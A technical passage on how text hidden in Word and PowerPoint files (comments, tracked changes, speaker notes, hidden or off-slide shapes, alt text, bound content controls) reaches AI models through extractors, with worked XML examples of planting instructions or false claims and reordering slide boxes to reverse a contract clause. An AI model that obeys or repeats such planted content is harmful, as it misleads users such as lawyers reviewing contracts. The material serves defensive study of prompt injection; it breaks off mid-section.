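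For other assistants, identifying the extractor doesn't establish whether the model receives comments and deleted text. Li saw GitHub's Copilot CLI convert documents with pandoc, which would drop both by default but include them with the `all` setting. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's web chat responded to eight kinds of hidden content in Word files as one version of pandoc would, and that GLM's matched Apache Tika. None of the eight was a comment or a revision, so these matches don't show how either service handles them. OpenAI says its API passes on the text of a .docx, but each row of the table above is a version of that text, so the statement doesn't establish whether comments or deletions are included.

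A customer of ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft 365 Copilot can test which of these kinds of text reach the model. The customer uploads a file with a different harmless marker in an insertion, a deletion, an open comment, a resolved comment and a reply, then asks the assistant to list every marker it finds. The result would apply only to that product on that day, and a missing marker could mean that the model received the text but overlooked it. The change to Claude's instructions is a reason to repeat the test.

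### How much testing exists

The main studies of hidden content in Office files provide little evidence on comments or tracked changes. None of the 21 mechanisms that Liu and colleagues confirmed involves either. They ran each extractor with one set of options, so they could have missed text that appears only with other settings, such as pandoc's `--track-changes=all`. Li's five attacks on working assistants did not use comments or tracked changes either.

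In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested 19 ways of hiding or altering text against five document loaders and reported that 74.4% of 357 attempts succeeded. This figure combines results for Word, HTML and PDF files, so it gives no separate rate for comments or deletions.

The case that these carriers are dangerous therefore rests mostly on how the file format and the extractors work. Documentation and source code are solid evidence that the text can reach a model through pandoc with `all`, and the user's report is solid evidence that comments can do so through Tika. We can only guess how often a model would repeat a false claim from a resolved comment or follow an instruction in one. The rates could differ from those for vanished text, because the words "comment" and "author" next to a sentence may lead a model to treat it as one person's opinion.

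### The contract-review problem

Suppose a supplier returns a services agreement with tracked changes and comments. The customer's lawyer asks an AI assistant which changes weaken the customer's position and which comments still need an answer.

With `accept`, the model reads that the supplier must give 60 days' notice, but not that the customer's draft said 30. It may review the supplier's proposals as though both sides had agreed to them. With `reject`, it reviews the customer's draft. Neither setting includes the comments, so the assistant can't do the second half of the request. It can do the job only if the extractor outputs both versions and the comments, with labels.

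But anyone who has had the file could have added to that material, including the supplier, its lawyers, and possibly people from an earlier deal if someone reused an old contract as a template. Some of their text may be in resolved threads that the customer's lawyer has never opened.

Filtering out anything that sounds like an instruction would not work here, because people often write instructions in comments. "Delete this clause" and "use last year's wording" are normal remarks in a negotiation, addressed to whoever edits the document next, which may now be the assistant. Ye and colleagues found that models infer the source of text largely from how it sounds. This is a particular problem with comments, because an honest comment can sound just like a request from the user.

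The assistant also can't ignore every instruction in a comment. If the lawyer asks it to "address the comments", it should carry out the instructions from the lawyer's colleagues. A request from the supplier to raise the notice period to 90 days is a proposal, which the assistant should report to the lawyer, who decides whether to accept it. A colleague's comment and the supplier's could have the same wording and differ only in the author's name.

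Pandoc's documentation suggests using `all` in scripts that accept changes only from a certain reviewer. Filtering by name is useful among people who trust each other, but a supplier could put the name of the customer's finance director on a comment approving a higher price. An application that knows who sent the file should treat every comment in it as coming from the sender's side, unless the same comment was already in the copy the customer sent out.

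The lawyer needs to compare the two copies because this also catches changes the supplier made with Track Changes off. These changes have no `w:ins` or `w:del` around them and look like agreed text in every view. Anthropic's instructions include a similar check on Claude's own work, which compares the edited file with the original and reports any change Claude failed to track.

Claude is also most likely to deal with the markup directly in legal work. An earlier version of the instructions, reproduced by Build with Claude, required Claude to make its edits as tracked changes in legal, academic, business and government documents. The current version tells Claude to delete symbolic links, which can point to other files on the computer, and warns there that Word files from outside parties are untrusted. It gives no similar warning about what people write in comments.

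An application should choose the setting to suit the request. For an ordinary summary, it can accept the changes, leave out the comments and tell the user how many of each the file contains. For a contract review, it has to include both, and it should keep each one's label in the final answer. If the assistant writes only that finance has approved the higher price, the lawyer has no reason to check. The answer should say that the approval appears in a resolved comment under the finance director's name, so that the lawyer can open the thread and ask the director.

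## Speaker notes, hidden slides and off-slide objects

The audience at a PowerPoint presentation sees only the projected slides. The presenter can also read notes on a separate screen, and anyone editing the file can open hidden slides, which the slide show skips. Many extractors return all of this text, so a remark meant for the presenter can end up in a summary written for a client.

### Speaker notes

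Microsoft calls the part that holds a slide's notes a notes slide. It has all the elements common to slides plus a few of its own. Here is one shape from a notes slide, shortened:

```xml
<!-- in ppt/notesSlides/notesSlide1.xml -->
<p:sp>
  <p:nvSpPr>
    <!-- the shape's number and name -->
    <p:nvPr><p:ph type="body" idx="1"/></p:nvPr>
  </p:nvSpPr>
  <!-- position and size -->
  <p:txBody>
    <!-- text box settings -->
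    <a:p><a:r><a:t>MARKER-SPOKEN</a:t></a:r></a:p>
  </p:txBody>
</p:sp>
```

The `p:ph` element marks this shape as the box that holds the speaker notes. PowerPoint shows this text in a pane below the slide in Normal view, the usual editing window, and to the presenter in Presenter View.

An author can also add other text boxes to a notes slide in Notes Page view, which lays out the slide and its notes as a printable page. These boxes don't appear in the notes pane below the slide in Normal view, so someone who reads every note there could miss text that an extractor reading every shape on the notes slide would return.

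According to *Notes Slide*, a design document for the Python library python-pptx, a notes slide stays in the file after the author deletes the notes. A program that checks whether a slide has notes must therefore look for text rather than just for the notes slide.

### Hidden slides

An author can right-click a slide and choose Hide Slide, usually to keep backup material out of a talk. PowerPoint records this with one attribute on the slide's outermost element:

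```xml
<p:sld show="0">
  <p:cSld>
    <!-- ordinary shapes containing ordinary text -->
  </p:cSld>
</p:sld>
```

Microsoft's *Slide Class* says that the `show` attribute is a true/false value and that a slide without it counts as shown. The value `false` therefore hides a slide just as `0` does, and a program that searches only for `show="0"` would miss slides hidden with `show="false"`. The text boxes on a hidden slide aren't themselves marked as hidden, so an extractor that reads them without checking the slide's `show` attribute can't tell that the slide is hidden.

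Developers can overlook hidden slides even when they handle other hidden content. Bitbucket's *OpenXML*, a bug report about a translation tool, says the tool skipped hidden Word and Excel content by default but extracted hidden slides. The reporter asked for the tool to skip hidden slides by default too, with an option to include them, and the project marked the issue as resolved.

Hiding a slide does little to conceal it from someone editing the file. Its thumbnail stays in the side pane, with a mark on the slide number, and one click opens it. The presenter can also jump to it during the talk.

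### Hidden shapes

PowerPoint can hide a single object and leave the rest of the slide alone. According to Indezine, a website about PowerPoint, authors do this in the Selection and Visibility task pane, which newer versions call the Selection pane. The setting becomes an attribute on the element that holds the object's name:

```xml
<p:sp>
  <p:nvSpPr>
    <p:cNvPr id="5" name="TextBox 4" hidden="1"/>
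    <p:cNvSpPr txBox="1"/>
    <p:nvPr/>
  </p:nvSpPr>
  <p:spPr/>
  <p:txBody>
    <a:bodyPr/>
    <a:p><a:r><a:t>MARKER-UNSEEN</a:t></a:r></a:p>
  </p:txBody>
</p:sp>
```

Hiding an object is PowerPoint's closest equivalent to `w:vanish` in Word. The object's text does not appear in the slide show or the editing window, and it leaves no gap on the slide. An editor can find the object by opening the Selection pane, which lists every object on the slide and marks the hidden ones. The list shows names such as "TextBox 4", so the editor has to make the object visible to read its text.

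### Text outside the slide

PowerPoint positions objects in English Metric Units (EMU), with 914,400 to the inch and 360,000 to the centimetre. The origin is the slide's top left corner, x increases to the right and y increases downward. An example file in the documentation for python-pptx has the standard widescreen size:

```xml
<p:sldSz cx="12192000" cy="6858000"/>
```

That is 13.33 by 7.5 inches, a ratio of 16:9. Suppose a text box on such a slide has this position and size:

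```xml
<a:xfrm>
  <a:off x="13000000" y="1000000"/>
  <a:ext cx="2000000" cy="500000"/>
</a:xfrm>
```

The box starts at x = 13,000,000 and the slide ends at 12,192,000, so the whole box is off the slide, starting 808,000 units (about 2.2 cm) past the right edge. Its text is still an ordinary run in the slide's part, so an extractor that ignores positions returns it with the rest of the slide's text.

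For an unrotated box at (x, y) with width cx and height cy, on a slide of width W and height H, a program can check four conditions. The box is completely outside if any of them holds:

- x ≥ W (beyond the right edge)
- x + cx ≤ 0 (beyond the left edge)
- y ≥ H (below the slide)
- y + cy ≤ 0 (above the slide)

The program has to read the slide's width W and height H from the file. A box at x = 10,000,000 is outside an older 4:3 slide, which is 9,144,000 units wide, but visible on a widescreen slide.

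Grouped objects need another step because a group can have its own coordinate system. The group's `a:chOff` and `a:chExt` elements give the origin and size of that system, and PowerPoint maps it onto the group's place on the slide:

slide x = group x + (object x − chOff x) × group width ÷ chExt width

If a group sits at x = 1,000,000, its internal origin is 13,000,000 and the two widths are equal, an object at x = 13,000,000 appears at x = 1,000,000, inside the slide. A filter that skipped the conversion would delete visible text. Conversely, a group placed beyond the slide's edge can contain objects whose own coordinates look normal.

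A box can also lie partly off the slide. One that starts at x = 11,000,000 and is 3,000,000 units wide has about 40% of its width on the slide. The font, alignment and line breaks determine which words are visible, so a program can't identify those words from the box's coordinates alone.

Off-slide text is easier to notice than a hidden shape. Troy's *Inspect document off slide content* shows a blank slide with a circle beside it in the editing area and notes that the circle won't appear in a printout or PDF. When the slide is zoomed to fit the window, someone editing the file may see a text box just past the slide's edge but would have to zoom out or scroll to find one farther away.

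PowerPoint's Document Inspector checks for off-slide content, but it doesn't detect off-slide objects with animation effects, according to Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks*. The exception makes sense for legitimate files, since an animation can move an object onto the slide during the show, but it also means that a clean result doesn't rule out off-slide text.

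Most text outside a slide is probably harmless. People drag spare text there while they work, and some place a title above the slide to give screen readers a name for the slide. Li found off-slide text in 15 of 312 real presentations and hidden slides in four.

### Covered text

Text on a slide can also be hidden under another object. PowerPoint draws objects in the order the file lists them, so a later object covers an earlier one. A white rectangle over a text box on a white slide looks like empty space. The covered text stays in the file, as does a salary figure that someone covers with a black rectangle to redact it before sharing a deck.

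The Document Inspector's check for invisible content finds objects formatted as invisible, but Microsoft says it does not detect objects covered by other objects. Someone editing the file can find covered text by moving the top object or going through the Selection pane. A program would have to compare the positions of the two objects and check whether the top one is opaque. An image of the slide may not show reliably whether text is hidden, because programs can draw overlapping objects differently. Li rendered 26 test slides with both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and the results differed on only one. That slide had two fully overlapping boxes, which one of the programs drew illegibly.

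### Masters and layouts

A slide master is a template for a whole presentation, and layouts are variations on it for title slides, two-column slides and so on. Microsoft's *Working with slide masters* describes the master as a separate part with its own shapes, text formatting, headers and footers.

Only some of the text on a slide master appears on slides. PowerPoint shows text from an ordinary text box on the master, such as a company name, on every slide that uses the master, but a setting called `showMasterSp` can turn the master's shapes off. Microsoft's *NotesSlide Class* lists this setting for notes slides, and ordinary slides have it too. The text in the master's placeholders, such as "Click to edit Master title style", is only a prompt, and the slide's own title replaces it. A presentation may also include layouts that none of its slides use, and their text appears only if someone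 opens Slide Master view.

Li found that some extractors return text from slide masters, but did not count masters when measuring how often real files contain hidden content, because template text does not indicate risk. That is reasonable for stock placeholder text, but an attacker who distributes a template can write anything in a placeholder, even on an unused layout, and few people who download a template read its layouts.

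### Who sees what

| Text | People watching the show | Presenter | Someone editing in Normal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker note | Absent | Visible in Presenter View | Visible in the pane below the slide |
| Hidden slide | Skipped, unless the presenter opens it | Can jump to it | Visible as a marked thumbnail |
| Hidden shape | Absent | Absent | Only its name, in the Selection pane |
| Off-slide box | Absent, unless an animation moves it in | Same as the audience | Visible beside the slide, if that area is on screen |
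| Covered text | Absent, unless an animation uncovers it | Same as the audience | Visible after moving the object on top |
| Placeholder text on a master | Absent | Absent | Visible only in Slide Master view |

Li counts speaker notes as hidden because they don't appear in the slide show. Liu and colleagues don't count them, because they judge visibility by the editing window. They also exclude overlapping objects, because Office still draws the text underneath. The only PowerPoint mechanism in their catalogue is the hidden shape, which appears in neither the slide show nor the editing window.

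The editing window is the more realistic choice for someone who checks a file before uploading it, because a .pptx normally opens there. The slide show better fits someone who attended the talk or received the slides as a PDF, and later asks an assistant about the original file. That person may never have had a chance to see the notes.

### Why an assistant would read the notes

Slides often contain only a few words each, and the notes may contain most of what the speaker said. An extractor that dropped all notes would protect users from text planted there, but an employee who missed the talk and asked the assistant for a summary would get a poor one.

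Microsoft and Google both offer AI features that write or use speaker notes. Microsoft's *Add speaker notes to your presentations using Copilot* explains how to generate notes for one slide or the whole presentation, which the user can then keep or discard. According to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a copy of a Microsoft notice, Microsoft planned to move this feature into Copilot's chat-based Agent mode from mid-March 2026. Google's video program, Vids, can turn a presentation into a narrated video. Users who import slides with Gemini enabled can use their original speaker notes as the script instead of an AI-written one. A false claim in those notes could then become part of the narration, although the user can edit the script first.

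None of this establishes that Copilot reads notes when someone asks it for a summary. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in PowerPoint* says only that it answers questions "based on the content in a presentation", and doesn't specify whether "content" includes notes or hidden slides. Microsoft's *Summarize your presentation with Copilot in PowerPoint* gives a limit of about 40,000 words, which leaves room for notes but doesn't prove that Copilot uses them.

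Google says that Gemini's side panel in Google Slides displays a summary when the user opens a presentation that has text. It doesn't mention speaker notes or skipped slides, which is Google's name for hidden slides. In a test by the security company HiddenLayer, Gemini's summary reflected an instruction placed in the speaker notes. It is unclear whether Gemini reads skipped slides.

Anthropic's published instructions tell Claude to read .pptx files with markitdown. Li found that this extractor returns speaker notes, hidden slides and off-slide text.

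Customers of Copilot or Gemini can check whether the assistant reads this content by repeating the marker test for Word comments, with markers in a speaker note, a hidden slide, a hidden shape and an off-slide text box. Copilot's summaries include references to where in the presentation the information came from, which may help, though a reference to slide 4 alone would not show whether the text came from the slide or its notes. A tester who imports a .pptx into Google Slides should also check that the markers are still there, because the conversion could remove one before Gemini reads the file.

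### Reading order

All the text on Li's slide about the contractor and the client is visible. The slide exploits the file's lack of a reading order, which means each extractor has to apply its own.

To see what extractors do, Li made a slide with four boxes in two rows, A and B above C and D. The right-hand box in each row was slightly higher than its neighbour, and the file listed the boxes in a scrambled order. Five extractors produced three different results:

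| Rule | Output | Extractors |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the order in the file | C A D B | Python-pptx, Apache Tika |
| Sort by height, then from left to right | B A D C | Markitdown, Unstructured |
| Follow the visual layout | A B C D | Docling |

A strict sort by height treats even a tiny difference as a new row, so B, which is slightly higher than A, comes first.

The contract slide defeats the first two rules at once. Li's listing uses coordinates so small that the whole clause would fit inside one pixel, presumably for legibility. Scaled up to a real slide, the three boxes could look like this:

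| Text | Place in the file | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 1 | 7,000,000 | 2,999,998 |
| indemnifies | 2 | 4,000,000 | 2,999,999 |
| Contractor | 3 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

A person reads the boxes from left to right as "Contractor indemnifies Client", meaning that the contractor covers the client's losses. An extractor that takes the boxes in file order returns "Client indemnifies Contractor", which puts the obligation on the wrong party. An extractor that sorts them from top to bottom returns the same text, because "Client" has the smallest y and is therefore the highest box. The boxes' vertical positions differ by at most two units, and a pixel on an ordinary 96-dpi screen is 9,525 units high, so no one could see the difference.

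In Li's tests, several assistants repeated the reversed clause. A filter for hidden text can't catch this because no text is hidden. Checking that every extracted word appears on the slide also fails, because the words are the same.

The attack requires a sentence spread over several text boxes. If the clause were in one box, its runs would have a fixed order and every extractor would return it correctly. Splitting a contract clause this way is unusual, but diagrams, timelines and side-by-side comparisons often split text across boxes. An extractor can scramble these even without an attack if the author added the boxes out of order.

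A better rule is to group boxes at nearly the same height into one row and read each row from left to right, but it is hard to decide how much difference in height to allow. Li's Prism applies this rule to text boxes in Word, with a tolerance of about six points (76,200 units). Li then built eight slides in which one box was about seven points out of line. That is enough to defeat such a rule, though a person would still read the boxes as a single row.

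Word documents have the same problem with floating text boxes. In another of Li's examples, a paragraph says "the contract is valid", and a floating box containing "not" sits between the last two words, so a person reads "the contract is not valid". Markitdown leaves the box out and returns "the contract is valid", while Docling puts "not" after the end of the paragraph. Programs may also position the box differently, so two people who open the file in different software could disagree about what the contract says.

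## Alternative text on images and tables

Alternative text (alt text) describes a picture for people who cannot see it. When a screen reader, a program that reads documents aloud, reaches a picture, it speaks the alt text. Without alt text, the listener learns only that there is a picture, according to Microsoft's *Add alternative text to a shape, picture, chart, SmartArt graphic*. Sighted readers don't see alt text on the page, so it can carry hidden instructions. But authors write alt text for software to read, so an extractor that returns it is using it as intended.

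Good alt text often states facts, so a planted false claim could look exactly like legitimate alt text. Microsoft's *Everything you need to know to write effective alt text* recommends a sentence or two, and warns that describing a chart only as "a bar chart of sales over time" would not help a blind reader. The alt text should also say what the chart shows, for example that one brand overtook another in July.

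### Where Office stores it

Word keeps a picture's alt text in the `descr` attribute of an element called `wp:docPr`:

```xml
<w:drawing>
  <wp:inline>
    <wp:docPr id="1" name="Picture 1"
              title="MARKER-TITLE" descr="MARKER-PICTURE"/>
    <!-- size and image data -->
  </wp:inline>
</w:drawing>
```

PowerPoint stores alternative text in `p:cNvPr`, the same element that can hide a shape. Microsoft's *NonVisualDrawingProperties Class* lists this element for pictures, shapes, connecting lines, groups and the frames that hold tables and charts. An attacker could therefore put a prompt injection in the description of even a thin line on a slide, without needing a picture.

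An extractor that discards pictures is one of the applications that `descr` text is meant for. The standard's entry, reproduced in Microsoft's *DocProperties Class*, says the text is for assistive technology or "applications which do not display the current object".

Alt text is stored as an attribute, so a program that collects only `w:t` or `a:t` elements misses it. Fewer than half of the Word tools that Liu and colleagues tested return alt text.

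The `title` attribute dates from when Office's Alt Text pane had two boxes, Title and Description. Microsoft says most of its apps now have only Description, so the pane may not show a title that is still in the file. Other programs may ignore it too. A LibreOffice bug report describes a presentation with different text in the two attributes, where LibreOffice left its "Text Alternative" field blank instead of filling it from `title`.

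Word tables have two elements of their own, which Microsoft's *TableCaption Class* and Microsoft's *TableDescription Class* date to Office 2010:

```xml
<w:tbl>
  <w:tblPr>
    <w:tblCaption w:val="MARKER-CAPTION"/>
    <w:tblDescription w:val="MARKER-TABLE"/>
  </w:tblPr>
  <!-- rows and cells -->
</w:tbl>
```

Despite its name, `w:tblCaption` holds the title of a table's alternative text. The "Table 1" line that readers see beside a table is an ordinary paragraph. If an extractor prints `w:tblCaption` or `w:tblDescription` next to the table, the model could easily mistake it for that visible line.

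### How a user can read it

In Word or PowerPoint, right-clicking a picture and choosing View Alt Text opens a pane with the description. The Review tab has the same command under Check Accessibility. For a Word table, the text is on the Alt Text tab of the Table Properties dialog, according to Microsoft. The user has to open the pane or dialog for each object.

Office's Accessibility Checker doesn't help find planted text. It flags pictures that have no alt text or poor alt text, such as file names, web addresses and duplicated text. It doesn't check whether a description is true, so a picture described by a false sentence passes. It also doesn't report tables without alt text.

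### Descriptions that Office writes

Office writes some alt text itself. It used to describe every inserted picture automatically with an image-recognition model called Azure Vision, according to *Richer alt text in Word and PowerPoint, powered by generative AI* (Salma, 2025). Microsoft then switched to a generative model that writes a description only when the document's author requests one. Newer versions have brought back automatic descriptions on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models locally. Salma's *Automatic alt text generation in Word and PowerPoint on Copilot+ PCs* says the document's author can approve or edit the text, but doesn't explain whether an unapproved description stays in the file.

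The newer descriptions, written by a generative model, contain many more claims. Azure Vision described one chart as "A line chart of revenue", while the generative model described revenue growth at several restaurant companies from 2014 to 2018, including a dip at Darden in 2015 and steady growth at Panera. The added detail is much more useful to a blind reader, but gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

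Microsoft warns that the alternative text that Office generates may be inaccurate and says people should not use the feature for legal, medical, financial or employment decisions. Office shows this warning when it generates the text, and an extractor that returns only `descr` would omit it. An assistant reviewing a financial report could therefore rely on a chart description without knowing that a machine wrote it.

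Some automatic descriptions include a note in the text, such as "Description generated with high confidence". Microsoft tells authors to delete these notes. They are also not reliable evidence of where a description came from, since an attacker could add one to any sentence.

### Why it is hard to filter

The conflict rests on three premises: blind readers need alt text and accessibility rules require it, sighted reviewers rarely check it, and a model that receives it as body text cannot distinguish a caption from a planted sentence. The first is the strongest, and the other two need some qualification.

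The main accessibility standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its rule on text alternatives, explained in W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*, is at the most basic of three levels. Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act applies WCAG to federal agencies. The US General Services Administration (GSA) says the requirements cover electronic documents in any format, including Microsoft Office. Corada's copy of the regulation, *E205.4 Accessibility Standard*, lists four WCAG rules from which documents are exempt, and the rule on text alternatives is not among them.

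A separate rule will cover the web content and mobile apps of US state and local governments. Those with populations of at least 50,000 had until April 24, 2026 to comply, but the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) extended that deadline.

Text alternatives also make pictures readable to software. W3C's guidance treats CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, as a special case because a text version of the answer would let those programs solve them.

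The case for alt text is weaker for Word tables than for images, because a screen reader can read the data aloud from the table's cells. Microsoft still recommends describing tables.

It is plausible that sighted reviewers rarely check alt text, but this is an inference from how Office works, not a survey finding. Few people checking a 40-page report would open a pane for each picture. A blind colleague is more likely to notice a planted sentence because a screen reader reads it aloud, and may wonder why a chart's description mentions a vendor's approval. But if the sentence fits the chart, it can mislead both the colleague and the model.

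Whether a model can tell alt text from body text depends on the extractor. Here are two ways to output the same picture after a sentence of ordinary text:

```
Sales rose in every region. MARKER-PICTURE

Sales rose in every region. ![MARKER-PICTURE](image1.png)
```

The first doesn't separate the description from the report's own words. The second uses Markdown's image notation, which most models should recognize, but the notation doesn't show that the description is true. It is reasonable for a model to treat a sentence labeled as a chart's description as accurate, because alt text is meant to describe the chart.

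### What researchers have tested

The compliance report that Li built contained a second false claim, placed in a drawing's alt text, that a vendor had been approved. Li doesn't report separately how often assistants repeated it. In the controlled test, models received only the extracted text and were asked about security certifications, a question the vendor claim would not answer. The results therefore provide little evidence about alt text, though they are good evidence about the vanished run.

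Liu and colleagues tested alt text on its own. They made twenty Word files from excerpts of financial reports, with a false fact in a picture's alt text in ten and in a table's description in the other ten. With each type of file, some assistants repeated the false facts, which shows that alt text in a Word file can reach a model and end up in its answer.

Both studies hid factual claims in Office alt text but no instructions, so we can only guess how often a model would follow an instruction hidden there. If the extractor merges alt text with the body, an instruction would probably work about as well as it would in body text formatted as hidden. Labeling the alt text might make the instruction less effective.

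### Dropping alt text

The simplest defense is for the extractor to omit alt text, as Li's Prism does for Word files. An attacker then has to hide instructions elsewhere. The original file doesn't change, so someone who opens it with a screen reader still hears every description. WebAIM, an accessibility organization, ran over 100 test cases in Word and PowerPoint and found that alt text works very well in both.

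Removing alternative text makes the assistant less useful. If the application also discards a Word file's pictures, as OpenAI's API does, the model would receive neither a chart nor its description. A blind user who asked what the chart shows would get no answer, even though the author had described it. A sighted user who asked for a summary could also miss the report's main finding.

Removing alt text from the file itself would be much worse. A company that did this before sharing its documents would take the descriptions away from every blind reader, and a federal agency that did so could violate Section 508. An assistant could accidentally do the same damage if it rebuilt a document from extracted text that had no descriptions.

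Dropping alt text makes more sense where nobody needs it. Office lets authors mark borders and other ornaments as decorative, and screen readers then announce them that way. An extractor could safely ignore any description of them. It could also drop the descriptions of Word tables as long as it returns the cells.

### Labeling it as a description

An extractor can keep alt text and label it for the model, for example as "description of picture 3, not visible on the page". Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for all text that readers never see, so that a model can give it less weight than the body. They haven't built or tested such a system.

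Labeling claims that come from alternative text barely inconveniences screen-reader users and could even help them. Suppose the assistant answers that a vendor is approved "according to the description of a picture, though the page doesn't say so". The user's screen reader would have read the same description aloud, but without any sign that sighted colleagues couldn't see the claim. The assistant's answer includes that information, which gives the user a reason to ask a colleague about it.

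Labeling alternative text as such makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. An instruction that sounds like the user may still work inside a label, as it can inside the tags that Ye and colleagues tested. A false claim about a chart doesn't conflict with the label, because alternative text is expected to describe the chart.

The label also has to be hard to break out of. In Markdown, a closing square bracket ends the description, so an attacker could include one to make the words after it look like body text. The extractor should escape such characters or send descriptions in a separate field.

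Filtering alt text by length would not add much protection. Microsoft advises authors to write one or two sentences, but a false claim can fit in one, and a legitimate description of a complicated diagram may take several.

### Comparing it with the picture

An application could also use a vision model to check whether the description matches the picture. This would catch a sentence about vendor approval attached to a photograph of a warehouse, or a description of rising sales on a chart that shows them falling. To pass the check, the attacker would have to make the false claim visible in the picture, where a human reviewer could notice it.

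The vision model should describe the picture before it sees the alt text. Otherwise, a sentence planted there could influence the check meant to detect it. An attacker might also add faint words to the picture to support the false description. A vision model might read them even if people couldn't, as Tesseract did in Murray's tests.

Legitimate alt text often contains facts that the picture doesn't show. Microsoft tells authors to describe an object "and its context". A photograph's description may name the people in it or say where it was taken, and a vision model may be unable to confirm either. Chemeketa's *Alt-Text for Microsoft Word and PowerPoint*, a college's guide for its staff, is stricter and advises against including anything the graphic doesn't convey. If an application enforced this rule by deleting every description that didn't match the picture, blind users would lose useful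 context. It would be better to keep the description and flag for the model the parts that the picture doesn't support.

Some applications skip the comparison and have a vision model read the whole page. Li tried the compliance report in Notion, a document application where users can choose the model. Grok 4.6, which also used a vision model to look at the rendered page, was not misled in any of its ten trials, while the other three models were misled in all of theirs. But a picture of the page contains no alt text, so the vision model's description replaces the author's. Blind users would still get an answer about the chart, but they would lose any information from the author that the picture didn't show.

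## File parts that Office does not display

An Office file can contain text that does not appear on the page, such as the data behind a form field, the address behind a link or a header that no page uses. An attacker can use this text only if a program passes it to the model, which often does not happen.

### Text that no program reads

Researchers hid data in Office files long before language models read them. *New Steganographic Techniques for the OOXML File Format* (Castiglione, D'Alessio and colleagues, 2011) describes ways to hide a message in an ordinary-looking document and compares them against Microsoft's tool for cleaning Office files. *Steganographic methods for information hiding in MS-Office files* (D'Alessio, 2013) lists four methods. One uses the choice of compression algorithm for the files in the ZIP archive. Another puts the message in revision identifiers (`rsid`), codes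 that Word adds to the XML to track editing sessions.

Neither method would be much use for prompt injection, which depends on ordinary software returning the text by default, whereas a secret message can rely on a recipient who knows where to look. An extractor loses the compression choices when it unzips the archive, and it would not normally return `rsid` codes.

*Office Document Security and Privacy* (Müller, Ising and colleagues, 2020) is closer to the present problem. It describes attacks on users through legitimate features of Office formats rather than software bugs. One technique is content masking, and the slides for the paper include a file in OpenDocument, LibreOffice's own format, that Microsoft Office and LibreOffice parse differently. An extractor can also read different content from a file than Office does.

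Most attempts to hide text from readers while exposing it to extractors fail. Liu and colleagues built 412 test files in which Office displayed one marker and left another off the screen. At least one extractor returned the hidden marker from 163 of the files, and none returned it from the other 249. Many of the 412 files tested the same construction, so these figures are not counts of distinct hiding places.

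Word also ignores some parts of the archive. *Every Signature is Broken* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2023), a study of digital signatures on Office files, found that a part added to a signed document usually has no effect on the page, because the main text doesn't refer to it. The one exception it found is a type of part that Word displays without a reference.

Security software can also fail to read some parts of a file. Oracle's *Office Open XML Support* describes a document-cleaning product with a separate category for parts that the file references correctly but the product cannot parse.

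### A content control with two values

A *content control* is a region of a Word document that works like a form field. The document's author can bind it to a *custom XML part*, which holds data in a structure the author chooses. A company might keep a contract's figures in one custom XML part and display them throughout the document.

Here is a contract with one bound control:

```xml
<!-- customXml/item1.xml -->
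<deal xmlns="urn:example:deal">
  <cap>MARKER-DISPLAYED</cap>
</deal>

<!-- customXml/itemProps1.xml, shortened -->
<ds:datastoreItem ds:itemID="{11111111-2222-3333-4444-555555555555}"/>

<!-- word/document.xml -->
<w:p>
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">Liability cap: </w:t></w:r>
  <w:sdt>
    <w:sdtPr>
      <w:dataBinding
          w:prefixMappings="xmlns:d='urn:example:deal'"
          w:xpath="/d:deal[1]/d:cap[1]"
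          w:storeItemID="{11111111-2222-3333-4444-555555555555}"/>
      <w:text/>
    </w:sdtPr>
    <w:sdtContent>
      <w:r><w:t>MARKER-SAVED</w:t></w:r>
    </w:sdtContent>
  </w:sdt>
</w:p>
```

The control (`w:sdt`) already contains a run with the text MARKER-SAVED. When Word opens the file, it reads `w:dataBinding`, uses `w:storeItemID` to find the custom XML part with the same identifier, and follows the path in `w:xpath` to the `cap` element. Word then puts that element's text in the control, so the reader sees "Liability cap: MARKER-DISPLAYED".

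An extractor that collects `w:t` elements doesn't follow the binding. It returns "Liability cap: MARKER-SAVED", a value that never appears on the reader's screen.

| How the file is read | Text after "Liability cap:" |
|---|---|
| In Word | MARKER-DISPLAYED |
| By an extractor that collects `w:t` | MARKER-SAVED |
| By an extractor that skips content controls | None |
| By a program that prints every XML part | MARKER-SAVED, with MARKER-DISPLAYED elsewhere in the output |

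Six of the nine Word tools that Liu and colleagues tested returned the saved value. Li found that some extractors avoid the error only because they drop content controls altogether. With those extractors, the model receives no liability cap.

The mismatch can also arise by accident. A program that fills in contracts can replace the custom XML part without opening Word, leaving the template's old text in every run. The customer would see the right figures in Word, but an assistant would report figures from an earlier deal. Opening and saving the file in Word should fix this, because Word then writes the refreshed text into the runs.

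A search for hidden text won't find the mismatch, because neither value is formatted as hidden. A program has to follow the binding and compare the two values. Liu and colleagues found the kind of bound control they were looking for in fewer than 2% of their 2,000 ordinary Word files, which is rare enough to make this check practical.

A custom XML part that no control uses is much less promising for an attacker. Word doesn't display it, and a text extractor normally doesn't need to open it.

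### Field codes and their results

A *field* is an instruction that Word carries out to produce text, such as a page number or a date. The file stores both the instruction, called the field code, and its latest result:

```xml
<w:r><w:fldChar w:fldCharType="begin"/></w:r>
<w:r>
  <w:instrText xml:space="preserve"> IF 1 = 1 "MARKER-YES" "MARKER-NO" </w:instrText>
</w:r>
<w:r><w:fldChar w:fldCharType="separate"/></w:r>
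<w:r><w:t>MARKER-YES</w:t></w:r>
<w:r><w:fldChar w:fldCharType="end"/></w:r>
```

This field shows MARKER-YES if 1 equals 1 and MARKER-NO otherwise. The reader sees only MARKER-YES unless they press Alt+F9, which makes Word show the field's code instead.

The field code is in `w:instrText`, so an extractor that collects only `w:t` returns just the result shown on the page. A program that only strips the XML tags would also return MARKER-NO. None of the mechanisms that Liu and colleagues confirmed uses a field code, so there is little reason to think that ordinary extractors return field codes.

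Word doesn't update every field when it opens a file, so a field's result can be out of date. Word displays the old result until it updates the field, so the reader and the model get the same wrong text. With a bound content control, only the model gets the old value.

### Hyperlink targets

A link's text and its address are usually in different parts of the file:

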